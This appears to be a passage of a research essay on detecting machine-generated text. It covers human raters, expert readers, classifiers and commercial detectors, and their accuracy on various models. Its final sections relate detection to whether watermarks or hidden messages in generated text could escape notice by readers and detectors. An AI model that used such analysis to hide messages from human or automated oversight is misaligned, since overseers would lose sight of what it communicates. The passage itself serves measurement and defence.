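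However, the classifiers could fail on text sampled differently from their training text. One trained on text sampled from the 40 most likely tokens was right 90% of the time on such text, but only 57% on text sampled without the least likely 4% and 44% on text sampled from all tokens. A researcher who used only this classifier would have found no sign that text sampled from all tokens was detectable, although a classifier trained on such text detected it fairly well.

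These results are from the GPT-2 era, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the effect of length is general. When the software drew from all tokens or left out the least likely 4%, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 55% with two tokens to about 81% with 192. The students also improved as they read more. With short excerpts, they mostly mistook machine text for human writing, but with longer ones they made the opposite mistake about as often.

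A rating study in which every text is 30 words long can therefore understate how detectable the same method's longer texts are. If a researcher cut the texts to that length, this follows from the data-processing inequality, because cutting a text, like rating it, can remove evidence of whether a machine wrote it but cannot add any.

Researchers still need to match texts for length, because otherwise length could reveal the source. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* reports that ChatGPT tends to write more than people do for the same prompt, and that a classifier trained on such texts tends to mistake long human texts for machine-generated ones. Researchers studying detection should match the texts at about the length that readers will eventually see.

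### Adding the model's own probabilities

Ratings can miss a difference that is obvious to someone who knows what the model tends to write. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the best possible observer needs to know only the probability that a person writes a given text and the probability that the model does. If real and generated texts are equally common, this observer guesses "real" when the first probability is larger and "generated" when the second is.

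A model's owner can compute the probability the model assigns to any text, but nobody knows the probability that a person would write it. Hashimoto and colleagues estimated this human probability from their crowdworkers' average typicality scores. For sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred there, so they were a good substitute for the unknown probability.

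Each text then becomes a point on a plane, with its average rating on one axis and the logarithm of the model's probability, divided by the text's length, on the other. To guess a text's source, a simple classifier looks at the 16 nearest other points and takes the majority. Hashimoto and colleagues ran it with and without the model's probability. Their error rates translate into these shares of right guesses:

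| Texts | Ratings alone | Ratings and model probability |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines, temperature 1.0 | 71% | 74% |
| News headlines, temperature 0.7 | 54% | 87% |
| Chat replies, temperature 1.0 | 72% | 72% |
| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 54% | 76% |
| Single news sentences, temperature 1.0 | 56% | 57% |

At the lower temperature, the models favoured likely words, and their texts improved so much that ratings alone could barely distinguish them from human texts. But the headlines became easier to recognise for anyone who could see the model's probabilities, because the model had almost stopped writing many of the things that people write. For example, a journalist wrote in a headline that the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, would "shake up front office". The model very rarely used "front office" for a club's management, so a headline with that phrase was probably human.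 Crowdworkers couldn't have known this, and they rated the journalist's headline and the model's clumsier one about equally typical.

Each percentage comes from 100 real and 100 generated texts, so it could easily be off by five points or more. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote a text can't use this method directly, but anyone can compute probabilities with a model whose weights are public.

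### Natural writing and suspected authorship

In the worked example, generated texts got lower ratings than real ones. If the two columns were swapped, so that generated texts got more 5s, an observer who knew this could guess "generated" for every 5 and still be right 56.5% of the time, while one who assumed that the best writing was human would be right only 43.5%. The ratings therefore show a difference between generated and real texts, but not whether readers know which kind gets higher ratings.

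In a rare set of ratings collected by Xu and Malkin, two researchers scored participants' written survey answers on separate five-point scales for polish, detail and likely use of a language model. Answers from suspected AI users scored significantly higher for polish and detail, and would probably also have scored higher on a scale that rewards error-free writing. The two researchers agreed more about AI use than about polish, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 against 0.63. There was no certain record of which answers a model had written, so these scores can't give a detection rate.

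Average scores can hide disagreement about authorship too. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell had 68 translators score three Italian short stories from 0 (human) to 10 (machine). ChatGPT had written two of them, and the novelist Alberto Moravia had published the third in 1954. The averages were all near the middle of the scale, at 4.8 for Moravia's story and 4.2 and 5.6 for the other two. But 11 translators scored Moravia's story as human and both others as machine-written, with a gap of at least four points, and 9 did the reverse.

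Farrell calculates that guessing would produce 11 or more right answers only about 2.5% of the time, and concludes that these translators used analytical skill. That figure is based on a 1 in 12 chance of guessing the right pattern. If guessers assumed that at least one story was human, which Farrell considers possible, the chance is 1 in 9 and the figure rises to 13%. The 9 reversed answers also suggest another explanation, that perhaps about 20 translators noticed that one story was unlike the others and then had to guess what that meant. They may also have noticed Moravia's style or the language of the 1950s, and with only one human story, the experiment can't separate these possibilities. Farrell reports that correct grammar often misled the translators.

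Readers also use "AI-generated" as a complaint about quality. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia studied 863 critical reviews of bestselling books on Amazon. Some reviewers meant only that a book was shallow or formulaic. Others pointed to evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who didn't seem to exist. The book that drew the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship. Dibia doesn't establish whether a model wrote any of the books.

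Asking people to choose the human text doesn't guarantee a valid test either. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, showed judges pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one a human had written. All the writers had used a chatbot, so there was no clearly right answer, and the judges' choices recorded which piece seemed more human. Some writers had been warned to expect a check by an AI detector, and judges picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. This result is statistically significant if all 1,999 choices are independent, but the choices concern only 41 pieces by 21 people, and a few unusually personal or clumsy pieces could account for it.

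A study that needs both naturalness ratings and judgments of authorship should collect all the naturalness ratings first, because asking about authorship reveals that some texts may come from a machine. Raters should also be able to say that both texts, or neither, seem machine-written.

### How well people do when asked directly

*Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a 2026 review by Ramos, covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise machine-made text, images or voices. In 17 of them (2,285 participants), the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance. In six (916 participants), they concluded that people could, and in the rest they drew no clear conclusion. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%.

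The review has large gaps, most of which Ramos acknowledges. Ramos searched only the Scopus database, which may miss recent computer science papers, and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results. The studies also differ too much to combine into one figure, since they cover restaurant reviews, radiology reports, exercise plans and a poem judged by two poets.

Ramos's margins of error make successful detection hard to recognise in small studies, because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, however many texts each one judged. Two raters of university applications recognised machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the margin of error for such a result extends down to about 33% accuracy, so Ramos could not count it as clearly better than chance. The two raters' results are still strong evidence that those particular statements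 were detectable, though two people can't represent everyone who reads applications.

One study in the review suggests that people are better at telling a machine from a person when they know they might meet a machine. Its 21 participants, all women, chatted with a partner that was either a person or a language model. Accuracy was 85% when they knew beforehand that the partner might be an AI, and 52% when they didn't. The figures are rough because there were so few participants, and people can ask testing questions in a conversation but not of a finished text. Still, crowdworkers who rate naturalness without a warning are in the same position as the participants who didn't know, unlike a suspicious outsider.

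The review's averages also provide little information about people with a lot of relevant experience. Russell and colleagues found their skilled readers partly by accident. One of the first five people they hired, who edited language models' text every day, was almost perfect at detecting machine-generated text. They then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all of them did well. None received training or feedback.

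These five then judged four more sets of 60 articles, half of them machine-generated. The generated articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one set, from GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing in another, and from OpenAI's o1-pro in the other two, with and without instructions to sound more human. On the two o1-pro sets, four of the five still caught between 87% and 100% of the generated articles. The fifth relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author, and caught 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the humanised ones. The majority vote made up for that judge's misses almost entirely.

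The skilled readers knew which words the models overused. They noticed that journalists keep writing "says", while models tend to use verbs such as "notes" and "explains". The inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word and any neutral tone. Their confidence was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the skilled readers, so confidence was a poor indicator of skill.

This evidence is limited to five people whom the researchers recruited for their background, nonfiction articles, and models from 2024. It shows that some readers could recognise such text very well, but not how common those readers are or whether they would do as well with the newest models. In a larger study of news fragments, Loth and colleagues found that domain expertise predicted accuracy better than political views did, and that participants struggled to keep up their performance as they tired. Even if crowdworkers average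 50%, then, a few people may recognise nearly everything, and a watermark or hidden message that has to escape notice must get past them too.

### How well classifiers do now

Classifiers improved greatly between 2024 and 2026. Desai and colleagues tested 72 language models on 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. The best model with public weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83%.

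On the full collection of about 36,000 documents, the commercial detector Pangram recognized 97% of the generated documents, matching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and flagged none of the English human documents. One member of the team works for Pangram, but the general-purpose models did just as well. By the h − f rule, the TV between these human and generated documents is at least about 0.97.

Some of the public test documents might have been in the training data, so Desai and colleagues also tested the models on 200 newer stories. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. Of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classed as human, Gemini flagged 0.5% as machine-generated, and some of those flags may have been correct.

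Such a check is also cheap. At list prices, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram cost $376. A researcher can easily run one on the texts that crowdworkers rate, which compares people and software on the same material and shows how well the detector works on texts much shorter than these documents.

Human writing that a model has edited is harder to recognise. The strongest models classified 77% to 81% of such documents correctly. Desai and colleagues counted even very lightly edited texts as machine prose, and in the lightest version of one test set, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Software that replaces a few words to carry a watermark also leaves most of the human text intact, so these figures are a better guide to watermarked texts than the 97%. They are still imperfect, because a language model polishing a text makes different changes from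 software storing a message.

A detector's usefulness to an outsider also depends on whether they are looking for generated text or for hidden messages. A detector that recognises 97% of generated documents is a serious problem for someone who passes off a generated text with a hidden message as human writing. If the sender openly uses a chatbot, the same detector does not reveal the message, because ordinary chatbot text would trigger it too. The relevant test is then whether an outsider can tell generated texts with a message from generated texts without one. Neither the crowdworkers' comparison with human writing nor the detector's high score measures that.
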